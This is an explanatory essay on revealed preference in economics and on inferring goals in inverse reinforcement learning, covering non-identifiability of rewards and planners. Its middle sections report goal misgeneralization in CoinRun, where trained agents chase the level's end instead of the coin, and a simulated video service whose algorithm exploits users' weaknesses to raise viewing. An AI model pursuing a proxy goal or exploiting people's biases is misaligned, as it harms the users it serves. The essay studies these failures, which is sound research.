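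One reply is to describe the options more finely, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples count as different options and the conflict disappears. But an observer who can split options without limit can make any behaviour look consistent. The observer must already know something about what the guest cares about to tell that politeness matters and the colour of the bowl does not.

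Hausman (2011) holds in *Revealed-Preference Theory* that preferences determine choices only together with beliefs, so an observer can't infer either from a choice without knowing the other. If Ana buys lunch at the bakery because she wrongly thinks the café next door is closed, she may still prefer the café, even though it was open and she chose the bakery. In an example that Beck takes from Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. A prediction that Sam will order wasabi again would probably be wrong. Beck notes that models of shopping usually avoid this problem by assuming that shoppers know everything relevant about their options.

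Choices can also fail to reveal preferences over outcomes that no one controls alone. Suppose Ana and a friend can each go to one of two cafés. Both would most like to meet at the first, but would rather meet at the second than miss each other. Ana's choices can reveal that she goes wherever she expects her friend to be, but neither ever chooses between meeting at the first café and meeting at the second. Rubinstein and Salant use a game with this structure to show that even judging one outcome to be better for both players can depend on preferences that no choice in the game reveals.

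Sen's earlier essay, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), examines the premise that people's choices aim at what they prefer. In its example, two prisoners would each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither confessed than if both did. If both keep silent because they follow a code of loyalty, they act as if each cared about the other's sentence. But each may care only about his own and still accept the code, so the preferences inferred from their silence may differ from the ones they have.

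### Preference as a summary of choice

These objections assume a *mental reading* of preference, on which a preference is a state of mind that causes choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer rejected that reading for economics in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). On their *behavioural reading*, saying that someone prefers x to y means only that they would choose x over y. They judge a theory by the choices it predicts, so two theories that predict the same choices have the same content. An economist who uses the word this way makes no claim about what went on in the employer's or the prisoner's mind, so facts about their minds can't refute what the economist says about their preferences.

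Hausman answers that Gul and Pesendorfer misdescribe what economists do. Economists combine preferences with beliefs to explain choices, and many of their models represent the two separately. The economist Ken Binmore accepts that a preference can't explain a choice, the consequence that troubles critics most. In his view, we say that Pandora prefers b to a because she chooses b, not the other way round.

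A later defence, *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020), concedes that economists need to know an agent's beliefs to describe the options, but still treats preference as a pattern of choice. As Beck reports the proposal, a description must fit what the agent believes about each option and include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the choice. Under this proposal, Sam chose "what looks like avocado cream", so the prediction about wasabi no longer follows. Beck objects to the second requirement because the features that would change a choice are just the ones the agent's motives respond to, so finding them amounts to finding out about the motives.

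Beck's objection seems right about what the observer has to learn, though Thoma could reply that the observer can learn it by varying the features and watching the choices. Thoma and Hausman agree that an observer who didn't know what Sam believed would describe the choice wrongly, and this matters more for inferring goals.

Thoma also questions whether people have the mental preferences that critics refer to. In an example from *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices, an economist must credit her with preferences over options as detailed as "coffee on a day without an important meeting". She probably never formed preferences that detailed, and on the first day she may not have thought about meetings at all.

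Beck replies that a mental state need not be conscious. Her preference could be whatever process in her responds to taste and to meetings, however it works. Whether a statement about her preference is mistaken then depends on the reading. Suppose an economist observes her only on days without meetings. "She always ranks coffee above tea" accurately summarizes the record, but it is false as a claim about the process behind her choices, as her choice on the next day with a meeting will show.

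Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, argues that a behavioural preference can explain choices if it is a disposition to choose in a certain way, not just a list of past choices. The main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two groups, which Vredenburgh calls dogs and cats, live on a grid. Each animal stays put if a certain share of its neighbours belong to its own group, and otherwise moves to the nearest free spot that meets this condition. When the groups are about the same size, a required share below a third leaves them mixed, while a higher share separates them. Changing the disposition changes the pattern, so on a common account of causation the disposition helps cause the pattern. This holds whether an animal moves out of fear, habit or affection. An earlier defence, *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2019),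 reached a similar conclusion without relying on causes, by treating explanation as the unifying of many facts.

Beck doubts that a single choice can cause later choices in the way a preference does. If someone jogs a woman's hand so that she picks up tea instead of coffee, her later choices between the two will stay the same, because whatever makes her like coffee hasn't changed. This counts against equating a preference with single acts of choosing. A disposition to choose lasts longer, but Beck asks how it then differs from a mental state defined by what it does. At that point the dispute may only be about wording. Either way, inferring goals from outcomes can go wrong. In Schelling's model, dogs and cats can end up in separate districts even though none of them was aiming for that and each would have been content in a more mixed district.

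### From what people choose to what is good for them

A summary of choices is enough to predict what people will buy, at least while conditions stay similar. Economists also use preferences to say which policies make people better off. Gul and Pesendorfer extend the behavioural reading to this use and define welfare as "synonymous with choice behavior", so "she is better off with x" means only that she would choose x. This can't be false if the record of her choices is right, but it gives nobody a reason to provide x. Her being better off in the ordinary sense would give a reason, but inferring that from her choices requires assuming that she understands her options and chooses well.

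Rubinstein and Salant think it would be absurd to treat the choices of a person who minimises happiness as a guide to that person's well-being. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, raises a different difficulty. If something inside a closed box picks x over y, then by the choice-based definition of welfare, x is better for it. If we then learned that the box contained a machine, most economists would withdraw the claim. Choices alone can't justify withdrawing it, because for any finite set of choice problems one could build a machine that chooses exactly as a given person does. Claiming that certain machines do have welfare also requires an account of what makes things go well for a machine, which its choices don't supply.

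There are other reasons to give people what they choose, such as the belief that adults are entitled to run their own lives or that officials would make worse decisions for them. The economist Bernheim proposes a welfare standard that respects choices directly, without unverifiable assumptions about the objectives behind them. Someone can accept this standard and still doubt that a particular choice shows what the chooser wanted.

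The difference matters when a policy changes the menu. Suppose Caliari and Petri's restaurant stops serving frogs' legs, which nobody orders. If the diners have consistent preferences, they all eat what they ate before and nobody is worse off. If they are the switchers, they all change dishes, perhaps because they no longer see a sign of a skilled kitchen on the menu. The restaurant's sales would still be half chicken and half steak in both cases.

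## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

Rubinstein and Salant describe a person who minimises happiness. An observer who sees only choices cannot tell this person from someone with unusual tastes who chooses well. The same is true of any agent that may make mistakes, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. Agents that never make mistakes present a milder difficulty, because several goals can lead to the same behaviour.

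### Several goals behind one perfect policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. There are many, and they always include the function that assigns zero reward to everything, since every policy is equally good under it. Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This selection rule excludes the zero-reward function, but it isn't evidence about what the agent wants.

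Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best, and neither does adding a bonus that a later penalty cancels. Suppose Ana gains 4 points for entering the town square and loses 4 for leaving it. Every route that ends outside the square has the same total as before, so the bonus does not change which of those routes is best.

Other differences matter as soon as the surroundings change. Suppose one reward function gives Ana 10 for arriving at the bakery, and another gives her 10 for turning left at the square. While the left turn leads to the bakery, the same walk is best under both. If the town then closes that street, so that the way to the bakery is on the right, Ana will turn right if she is rewarded for arriving, but will end up somewhere else if she is rewarded for turning left. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement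 Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied this ambiguity for the three models of choice that most programs use, one perfect and two noisy. They proved that it does no harm while a program uses the inferred reward function in the environment where it learned it, but that good results are not guaranteed in a new one.

### What the CoinRun agent was after

The CoinRun agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) is an example of the same ambiguity. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always by the wall at the right-hand end. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies skilfully on its way to the end, but it ran past the coin even when it was right in front.

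After this result, the agent could still have been either heading for the wall or just moving right. To distinguish these goals, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so those estimates did not match its behaviour.

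Counting successes here would have been misleading evidence that the agent was after the coin at least some of the time. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only cycled through three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

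Engineers can prevent the problem by including training levels where the possible goals lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese that is in the top corner of a maze in 99 levels out of 100. A mouse that ignores the cheese and always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the possible reward, so training that stops within 1% of the best score can leave this behaviour uncorrected.

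In two of the three simulated games, standard training went wrong unless about 10% of the levels separated the goals. In the third, 1% was enough. A method that seeks out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score was usually more reliable, and in the cheese-in-the-corner game it needed only 1%. However, it relies on a correct score for those levels, which an engineer who sets the score has but someone trying to infer another agent's goal does not.

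An agent's earlier training also affects what it pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in mazes, most of them on one object and then another. They then let each agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs. The choices were fairly consistent. After giving every object a single score per agent, the researchers could predict which object the agent would reach more often for about 90% of the pairs they had held back. After training on the second object, agents still favoured features of the first, which an observer who saw only the last stage of training could not have anticipated.

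Brown and Young found that their agents usually paid more attention to shape than to colour. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour instead, choosing a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Reaching the yellow line in training was equally good evidence for a goal of reaching yellow objects and a goal of reaching lines.

### Planners and reward functions

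In these experiments, researchers assume that the agent is good at achieving its goals. When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, the researchers concluded that the coin was not its goal. The behaviour also fits an agent that wanted the coin but wrongly believed it was at the right-hand end. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer can infer without assuming competence.

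In their model, an agent has a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders. The agent's policy π is what the planner produces from the reward function, so

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π, meaning what the agent would do in every situation. From π, the observer must infer the agent's reward function R and its planner p, which maps reward functions to policies.

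"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A planner here is any mapping from reward functions to policies, including one that ignores the reward function and always outputs the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. It also doesn't rule out any planner that can produce the policy, because each such planner does so from some reward function.

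Take Ana's distracted left turn on the way to the station, and suppose the observer also knows what she would do on every other morning, distracted or not. All of these explanations fit everything the observer knows:

| Explanation | What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To reach the station | Well, except when distracted |
| Perfectly rational | To take exactly the steps she takes | Always takes the step she likes best |
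| Perfectly anti-rational | To avoid exactly the steps she takes | Always takes the step she likes least |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule for each situation |
| Ordinary, reversed | To stay away from the station | Badly, except when distracted |

The perfectly rational explanation uses a reward function that gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to any other, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward at each moment. Negating both the reward function and the planner gives the anti-rational explanation. The negated planner, −p, treats every reward function as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Negating both parts of the ordinary explanation also leaves the behaviour unchanged, because −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

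Asking Ana doesn't settle the matter by itself, because her answer is more behaviour. If the reversed explanation is true, she says "the station" because she is as bad at stating her goals as she is at pursuing them. An observer who believes her is assuming that she states her goals more reliably than that explanation implies.

The choice of explanation matters a lot to someone who wants to help. Suppose a friend can drive Ana to the station or keep her away from it. The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, so if the friend chooses wrongly, Ana ends up 2 points worse off than she could have been. Tossing a coin reduces her expected loss to 1 under both explanations, and no other plan has a lower worst-case expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of this kind by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever a helper does, some reward function makes the loss at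 least half the worst possible loss.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a video service to show the harm that confusing users' preferences with their weaknesses can do. Whether a user finished a video depended equally on how well it matched the user's preferences and on how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, matched the user's weaknesses. When a program used information about both to maximise viewing, users finished 77% of its videos but were worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of about −2.4. When a program used preferences alone, users finished only 46%, with an average score of about +3. The sizes of these scores depend on the formula the researchers chose for the users' benefit, but the simulation shows that a finished video can be weak evidence that somebody wanted to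 watch it.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Most of the explanations in the table seem contrived, but they are among the simplest by the measure Armstrong and Mindermann used. This measure, *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a complete description of something. Scientists normally deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones, but under this measure that preference would not rule these out.

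Suppose the shortest program for Ana's whole policy is a million characters long. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour can be turned into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. If that instruction takes 100 characters, a fitting pair must be at least 999,900 characters long, because otherwise the pair plus the instruction would be a shorter program for the policy. The perfectly rational pair can be built by adding to the policy "give a reward of 1 for whatever this policy does, and pick the action with the highest reward". If that also takes 100 characters, the pair is at most 1,000,100 characters long, which is within 200 characters of the shortest possible. The anti-rational and indifferent pairs are about as short.

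The ordinary explanation is probably more complex, because besides reproducing what Ana does, it has to specify which of her steps are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation must identify this as a bias and also specify how much of each price is due to it, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about which choices are rational, both within and between cultures, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. These points make the added complexity plausible, but they present it as a conjecture, not a theorem.

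Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish the ordinary explanation from its reverse. The two differ by only two minus signs, so they are almost the same length.

The exact lengths depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know the right explanation first. Another proposal requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three extreme pairs, each of which puts nearly all the complexity on one side. But an explanation that treats Ana as indifferent in some situations and perfectly rational in the others can still meet the requirement. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

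The shortest program for Ana's policy may well contain something like a goal and a method of pursuing it, since "she heads for the station" summarises a lot of mornings. That would be a reason to look at how the program works. But a test of length alone still doesn't favour the ordinary explanation over the perfectly rational one, which can include that whole program as a description of which steps Ana likes.

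### Why watching in more places does not settle it

When researchers moved the coin, they could conclude that the CoinRun agent was trying to go right because they could assume it was competent. Changing the environment to infer goals works in general for an agent that always chooses perfectly. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that observing such an agent under every possible set of rules for how the environment responds leaves only harmless ambiguities about its rewards, such as whether they are all doubled.

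If an agent may err, observing it in a new environment only adds more behaviour to explain. If the town moves the station, Ana will head for the new site. Her behaviour will still fit both the ordinary explanation, that she wants to get there, and the reversed one, that she is trying to avoid it and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes that the observer knows the agent's behaviour in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

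The noisy model of choice used for relabeling runs shows how competence and goals can stand in for each other. Add a number β for how reliably the agent picks better options, so that the probability of picking an option is proportional to e^(β × value). Suppose Ana turns right three times as often as she turns left. Then

β × (value of right − value of left) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

If β is 1, turning right is worth 1.1 more to her than turning left. If β is 0.1, it is worth 11 more, which changes only the scale. But if β is −1, meaning she tends to pick the worse option, turning right is worth 1.1 less. Her turns fit all three values equally well, so we can conclude that she prefers turning right only because the usual model requires β to be positive.

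Looking inside the agent may help when its behaviour fits more than one goal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who matches Bob's bet in a poker game. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is behaving as if his is even stronger. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see how it estimates the chance of winning. But the reader would have to be right that a variable called "chance of winning" represents that chance, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

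### Which assumptions might be enough

Every inference from experience needs assumptions. We predict that the sun will rise tomorrow, for example, even though past sunrises can't prove it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a general preference for simplicity is enough to resolve most problems of this kind, but not enough to infer an agent's goals. The observer also needs what they call *normative assumptions* about what counts as the agent's goal and what counts as its error, and behaviour alone can't supply them.

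People evidently have such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when they are being foolish. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that if someone is red in the face and shouting insults at you, they are probably angry with you, and that this is bad. Somebody would have to give a program even an assumption that seems this obvious. Other assumptions are more open to dispute, such as that a person's moral values should outweigh their tastes.

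A modest assumption can rule out some explanations of Ana's behaviour. Suppose only that she pursues her goals better when she is paying attention than when she is distracted. This excludes the reversed explanation, on which she chooses well only when distracted, and the perfectly rational one, on which distraction makes no difference. If she walks to the station whenever she is paying attention, her left turn now looks like a mistake. But we didn't learn the assumption from her walks, and it could be false of someone who makes better decisions when they stop deliberating.

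The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, that the main difficulty is finding good enough assumptions. He imagined a program with unlimited computing power and complete data on what a person would do in any situation. It could predict the person perfectly, but it would predict their mistakes too. To do better than the person, it would have to know which choices were mistakes, and for that it would need a model of human error. Christiano doubted that a simple model would be enough, since human errors are about as complicated as the rest of human thought. His argument doesn't show that an imperfect model would be useless, and several groups have built such models.

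Evans and colleagues gave their program two kinds of error to look for, false beliefs and temptation. They model temptation by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how impatient the agent is. With a k of 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth 110 ÷ 2 = $55 now, so the agent takes $100 today. But if the $100 comes in 30 days and the $110 in 31, they are worth 100 ÷ 31 ≈ $3.23 and 110 ÷ 32 ≈ $3.44 now, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, it changes its mind and takes the $100. Some agents don't foresee such a change, like Alice, who stopped for donuts on her way to a vegetarian cafe. Others do, and take a longer route to the cafe to avoid passing the donut shop.

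In one test, an agent ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, taking the longer route. A program that allowed only for random errors inferred that the agent preferred donuts. A program that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that it preferred the cafe, because the detour made sense as a way of avoiding the donut shop. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. The two figures are similar, but both are near an even split, and 50 people are too few to show that most people would think the agent preferred the cafe.

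People's explanations also depended on what they assumed the agent knew. Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the agent knew the town and had been to the cafe before, and these people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Other groups, who were not told this, more often suggested that the agent had not known about a closer donut shop or had preferred the other one. The program ranked the explanations in much the same way. Because the researchers used human judgement as the standard, this agreement is evidence that the program's assumptions match people's, but not that those assumptions are correct.

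Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) modelled a different kind of error, in which agents plan only a limited distance ahead, act, and then plan again. Such an agent may use its only key on the wrong door and never reach the gem it wanted. Their program accounts for the plans a short-sighted agent could have had at each moment, so it can infer the goal even when the agent failed or doubled back. It did so more accurately than inverse reinforcement learning programs. The method suits cases where the final state is a poor guide to the goal, but someone must still decide in advance how the agent's planning might fail.

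Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid specifying the errors by training a neural network to imitate the agent's planner. In one version, they first trained the network on tasks with known reward functions. In another, they started with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, which cancelled part of the gain. Both versions still relied on a normative assumption, either that some of the goals are known or that people are nearly rational, though this is a weaker assumption than a complete list of biases.

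A person can also supply the missing assumption directly. Armstrong and his colleagues used a proprietary method from Aligned AI, a company he had co-founded, to produce two candidate reward functions for CoinRun, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then chose between two pictures that represented them. The person had to make only one choice because the program had already narrowed the possibilities to two. After further training with the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. When nobody chose and the agent pursued the average of the two functions, it got the coin in 65.42%.

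### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred goals. Skalse and Abate found that the standard models are robust to some errors but very sensitive to others. In particular, being slightly wrong about how much the agent discounts delayed rewards, or about how the environment responds to its actions, can make the inferred reward function very wrong.

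A small error about how much an agent discounts delayed rewards can make a wrong reward function fit its behaviour. Suppose an observer believes that each step of delay takes 10% off the value of a reward for Ana, while the true figure is 9%. She walks through the square to the bakery, which is worth 10 points to her. A second reward function also gives her 900 points for entering the square and takes away 1,000 when she leaves it on the next step. At a 10% discount, the delayed loss counts as 900 and cancels the gain, so both reward functions fit her walk equally well. At 9%, the loss counts as 910, so going through the square loses her 10 points, which is more than the delayed bakery is worth. A helper who adopted the second reward function and used the correct discount would therefore steer her away from the bakery.

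The program may infer the wrong goals without any sign of an error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, a 2025 paper on faster methods, notes that a well-defined reward function still exists when the model of behaviour is wrong, but it may not be the agent's. More data would then increase the program's confidence in the wrong answer.

These results show what can happen, and errors in practice may be smaller. Chan and colleagues (2021), whose experiments Skalse and Abate discuss, also found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves. Skalse and Abate recommend combining behaviour with other information and checking inferred reward functions carefully before using them. As with relabeled runs, accuracy matters less if the aim is only to train a program to imitate someone.

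Another option is to stop looking for a single answer. Bellot and colleagues treat the agent's beliefs about how the world works as uncertain too, and ask what the agent might do under any set of beliefs that fits its past behaviour. An observer could then predict, for example, that Ana will leave home by the front door, but not whether she will then go to the station or the bakery.

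## Telling a mistake from an unusual preference

In one version of her morning, Ana walks to the bakery because she thinks it is the station. Someone who knew this could still infer from her walk that she wants to reach the station. But inferring people's beliefs from their behaviour is hard, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it requires assumptions that behaviour can't supply. Economists have proposed two ways to supply them. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, use bets to measure people's beliefs, then work out which preferences would explain their choices given those beliefs. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, set aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding and respect the others.

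### Cake or death

Köszegi and Rabin begin by showing that standard revealed preference also relies on assumptions that no choice can test. Suppose a woman chooses cake over a painful death whenever she has the choice. An economist would conclude that someone deciding for her should give her cake. But this follows only if having a choice makes no difference to how she ranks the two. Write u(cake | menu) for how good it is for her to end up with cake when that menu was on offer. Her preferences might be

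u(cake | cake or death) > u(death | cake or death), but

u(death | only death) > u(cake | only cake).

She would then always choose cake, even though she would be best off if someone imposed death on her without asking. Letting her choose between "only death" and "only cake" would not reveal this, because both outcomes would then be available and the first inequality would apply again.

Presumably nobody has these preferences, but milder versions are believable. Bernheim describes a dieter, Norman, who is irritated by turning down tempting food, so how much he enjoys his lunch depends on what else was on the menu. If his town has only one restaurant, he may never get to choose between a menu of only pasta and a menu of only salad. His orders then don't show which dish someone should serve him when he isn't given a choice.

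### Bets that reveal a false belief

Köszegi and Rabin's method has three steps.

1. Assume just enough about a person's preferences for their bets to show how likely they think an event is. It is often enough that they want more money rather than less, and that money is worth the same to them whether or not the event happens.
2. Compare this belief with the real probability.
3. If the two differ, look for a theory of the person's preferences and mistakes that explains what they do here and in as many other settings as possible. The theory should also specify where people don't make the mistake, because their choices there show most directly what they want.

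Their main example is a fair coin. A woman can bet on tails or heads, and if the coin lands the way she bet, she wins $1 with probability 0.45 for tails or 0.55 for heads. If she thinks tails has probability p, she expects to win with probability 0.45 × p by betting on tails and 0.55 × (1 − p) by betting on heads. Tails is the better bet only if p is above 0.55. So if she bets on tails, she must think tails is more likely than it is.

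An experimenter can also measure p, the exact probability she assigns to tails. She names a cutoff q between 0 and 1, and then a number r is drawn at random from the same range. If r is at most q, she bets on tails and wins the dollar with probability 1 − r if tails comes up. If r is higher than q, she bets on heads and wins it with probability r if heads comes up. The two bets are equally good when p × (1 − r) = (1 − p) × r, which happens when r equals p, so she does best by setting q equal to p.

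Suppose someone betting on a fair coin gives the chance of tails as 0.50 before seeing any flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails in a row. The right answer is 0.50 each time, because earlier flips don't affect the next one. She may believe the gambler's fallacy, that tails is "due" after a run of heads. Or she may know the odds but like betting on tails after six heads and on heads after six tails. Her bets fit both explanations, but Köszegi and Rabin call the preferences in the second "wacky" and choose the first, partly because it also explains other things she does.

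For example, suppose the experimenter offers her two deals after six heads. She can have blueberries if tails comes up and huckleberries if heads does, or the other way round. She takes the first deal. After six tails she takes the second, and before any flips she doesn't mind which she gets. In fact, each deal gives her an even chance of either berry. Someone who knew this would be indifferent between the deals whichever berry they liked, so their answers would reveal nothing. But she believes that tails has a probability of 0.55 after six heads. If b and h are the values to her of blueberries and huckleberries, the first deal seems better than the second by

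(0.55b + 0.45h) − (0.45b + 0.55h) = 0.1 × (b − h).

She took the first deal, so b must be greater than h, which means she prefers blueberries. After six tails the difference is −0.1 × (b − h), and before any flips it is zero, so one preference explains all three answers. An observer who thought she just liked betting on a change couldn't tell which berry she preferred. The berry she ended up with wouldn't help either, since the coin determined which one she got.

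The same correction can recover a person's attitude to risk. Köszegi and Rabin imagine Giles and Fiona, who both value money by its square root. Giles knows that the coin is fair, but Fiona believes in the gambler's fallacy. Suppose that after six heads each of them can have either $16 on heads and $25 on tails, or $26 on heads and $16 on tails. The second deal is better because heads and tails are equally likely and its larger prize is $1 more. Giles takes it, since it is worth about 4.55 to him and the first deal is worth 4.50. Fiona thinks the chance of tails is 0.55, so she values the first deal at 4.55 and the second at about 4.49, and takes the first. An economist who allows for the fallacy can tell that Fiona values money exactly as Giles does, while one who ignores it might think that she sometimes prefers less money to more.

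Bets are harder to interpret when the person already has something at stake. Small investors often trade so much that fees take much of their returns. They may overrate the shares they buy, or they may enjoy trading and accept the fees as the cost of a hobby. Köszegi and Rabin suggest checking whether these investors would bet that their new shares will beat other shares. But they point out that an investor with money in the market will be poorer if it falls, and will probably value extra money more then. She might therefore bet on a crash she thinks unlikely.

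Even when someone has clearly made a mistake, it may be unclear which choice was mistaken. In another of Köszegi and Rabin's examples, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would commit to that now if she could. When the time comes, she chooses the anaesthetic. Her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she still wanted a birth without anaesthetic and couldn't go through with it. Her two choices fit both explanations, though Köszegi and Rabin think that economists can tell such theories apart by testing what else they predict.

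### Norma and the two boxes

In 2016, Bernheim set out a different approach, using the example of a woman called Norma. She can take either a closed red box of apples or a closed yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but now thinks the yellow box contains bananas. She likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears, so she takes the yellow box.

Bernheim distinguishes *direct judgments*, about things a person cares about for their own sake, from *indirect judgments*, about ways of getting them. Norma's direct judgment about fruit is fine, but her indirect judgment about the boxes is poor because her memory is wrong. One could object that fruit is also just a way of getting something else, such as enjoyment, so all her choices involve indirect judgments. Bernheim replies that she knows what apples and pears are like, so her choice between open boxes would still reflect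 what she wants.

On this view, economists should respect people's direct judgments, and their indirect judgments when these are correctly informed. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has found errors only in indirect judgments. If Norma knows exactly what eating apples is like, and an economist thinks she likes them too much, the two merely disagree about what makes a good life.

To infer people's preferences from their choices, an economist has to be able to identify mistakes. Many studies treat a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences, but they also infer those preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes, so they would need to know one before they could find the other. Bernheim illustrates the problem with American visitors to Britain, who often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although traffic comes from the right. Almost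 anyone would call this a mistake and pull them back, but that seems to assume we already know they want to cross safely. Calling the choice stupid only expresses the observer's opinion, and pointing to later regret assumes that the later view is the right one.

Bernheim's solution is to define a mistake without mentioning preferences. A choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

- the person's understanding of the options and their results conflicts with information the person had; and
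- the person would choose another of the available options in a setting where they didn't have this misunderstanding.

Norma meets the first condition because she had looked inside the boxes. She meets the second if she would take the red box after looking again. If she liked pears more than apples, she would still take the yellow box, so her original choice would have been right despite her faulty memory.

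An economist can check the first condition by asking Norma what she thinks is in each box. Her reaction when she opens the yellow box may also help. If she says she wishes she had picked the red one, she may only have changed her mind, but if she says she thought the yellow one held bananas, she has identified the error.

The definition avoids the circle, but it still assumes that Norma's answers show what she believes and that she tries to get what is good for her once she knows the facts. The person in Rubinstein and Salant's example, who always picks the option that brings the least happiness, might pass every factual test and choose the same way in every setting. The two conditions would then count none of these choices as mistakes.

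Bernheim's definition also doesn't cover every false belief that can mislead an observer. Ana thought the bakery was the station because it matched her friend's description. If that description was her only information, her belief fitted it, so she did not make a mistake by this definition. An observer would still be wrong to infer that she wanted to go to the bakery.

### When well-informed choices conflict

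A person's choices may still conflict after an economist has removed the mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel handle these conflicts with the *unambiguous choice relation*. One option is unambiguously better for a person than another if, in the remaining choices, the person never picks the second when the first is available. If the remaining choices are all consistent, this relation is the same as ordinary revealed preference.

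Suppose someone owns an object, and the lowest price they would accept for it varies between $3 and $5 depending on how a buyer words the offer. They always keep the object when offered $2, so keeping it is unambiguously better for them than $2. They always sell when offered $6. At $4, they sell under some wordings but not others, so neither option is unambiguously better. Bernheim concludes that owning the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them. He doesn't look for a true value within this range, partly because he doubts that people have a complete ranking of options before they choose.

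This range is enough to answer some questions about policy. If a programme provided the object, the person would be better off if it charged them $2 and worse off if it charged $6. If it charged $4, an economist couldn't say which. The economist might later discover that the person asked for more than $4 only when they had misread the object's description. The economist would discard those answers, and the range would shrink to between $3 and $4.

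The unambiguous choice relation avoids the circular preferences that can result from comparing options in pairs. It counts one option as unambiguously better than another only if the second is never chosen when the first is available. Suppose Norma picks an apple over a pear, a pear over a banana, and a banana over an apple. If each of these were unambiguously better than the next, she could never pick anything from a bowl containing all three, because a better fruit would always be available. But she will pick something, and if she picks the apple, she has chosen it when a banana was available, so the banana is not unambiguously better than the apple. Economists therefore need to know, or be able to predict, what she would take from the full bowl as well as from each pair.

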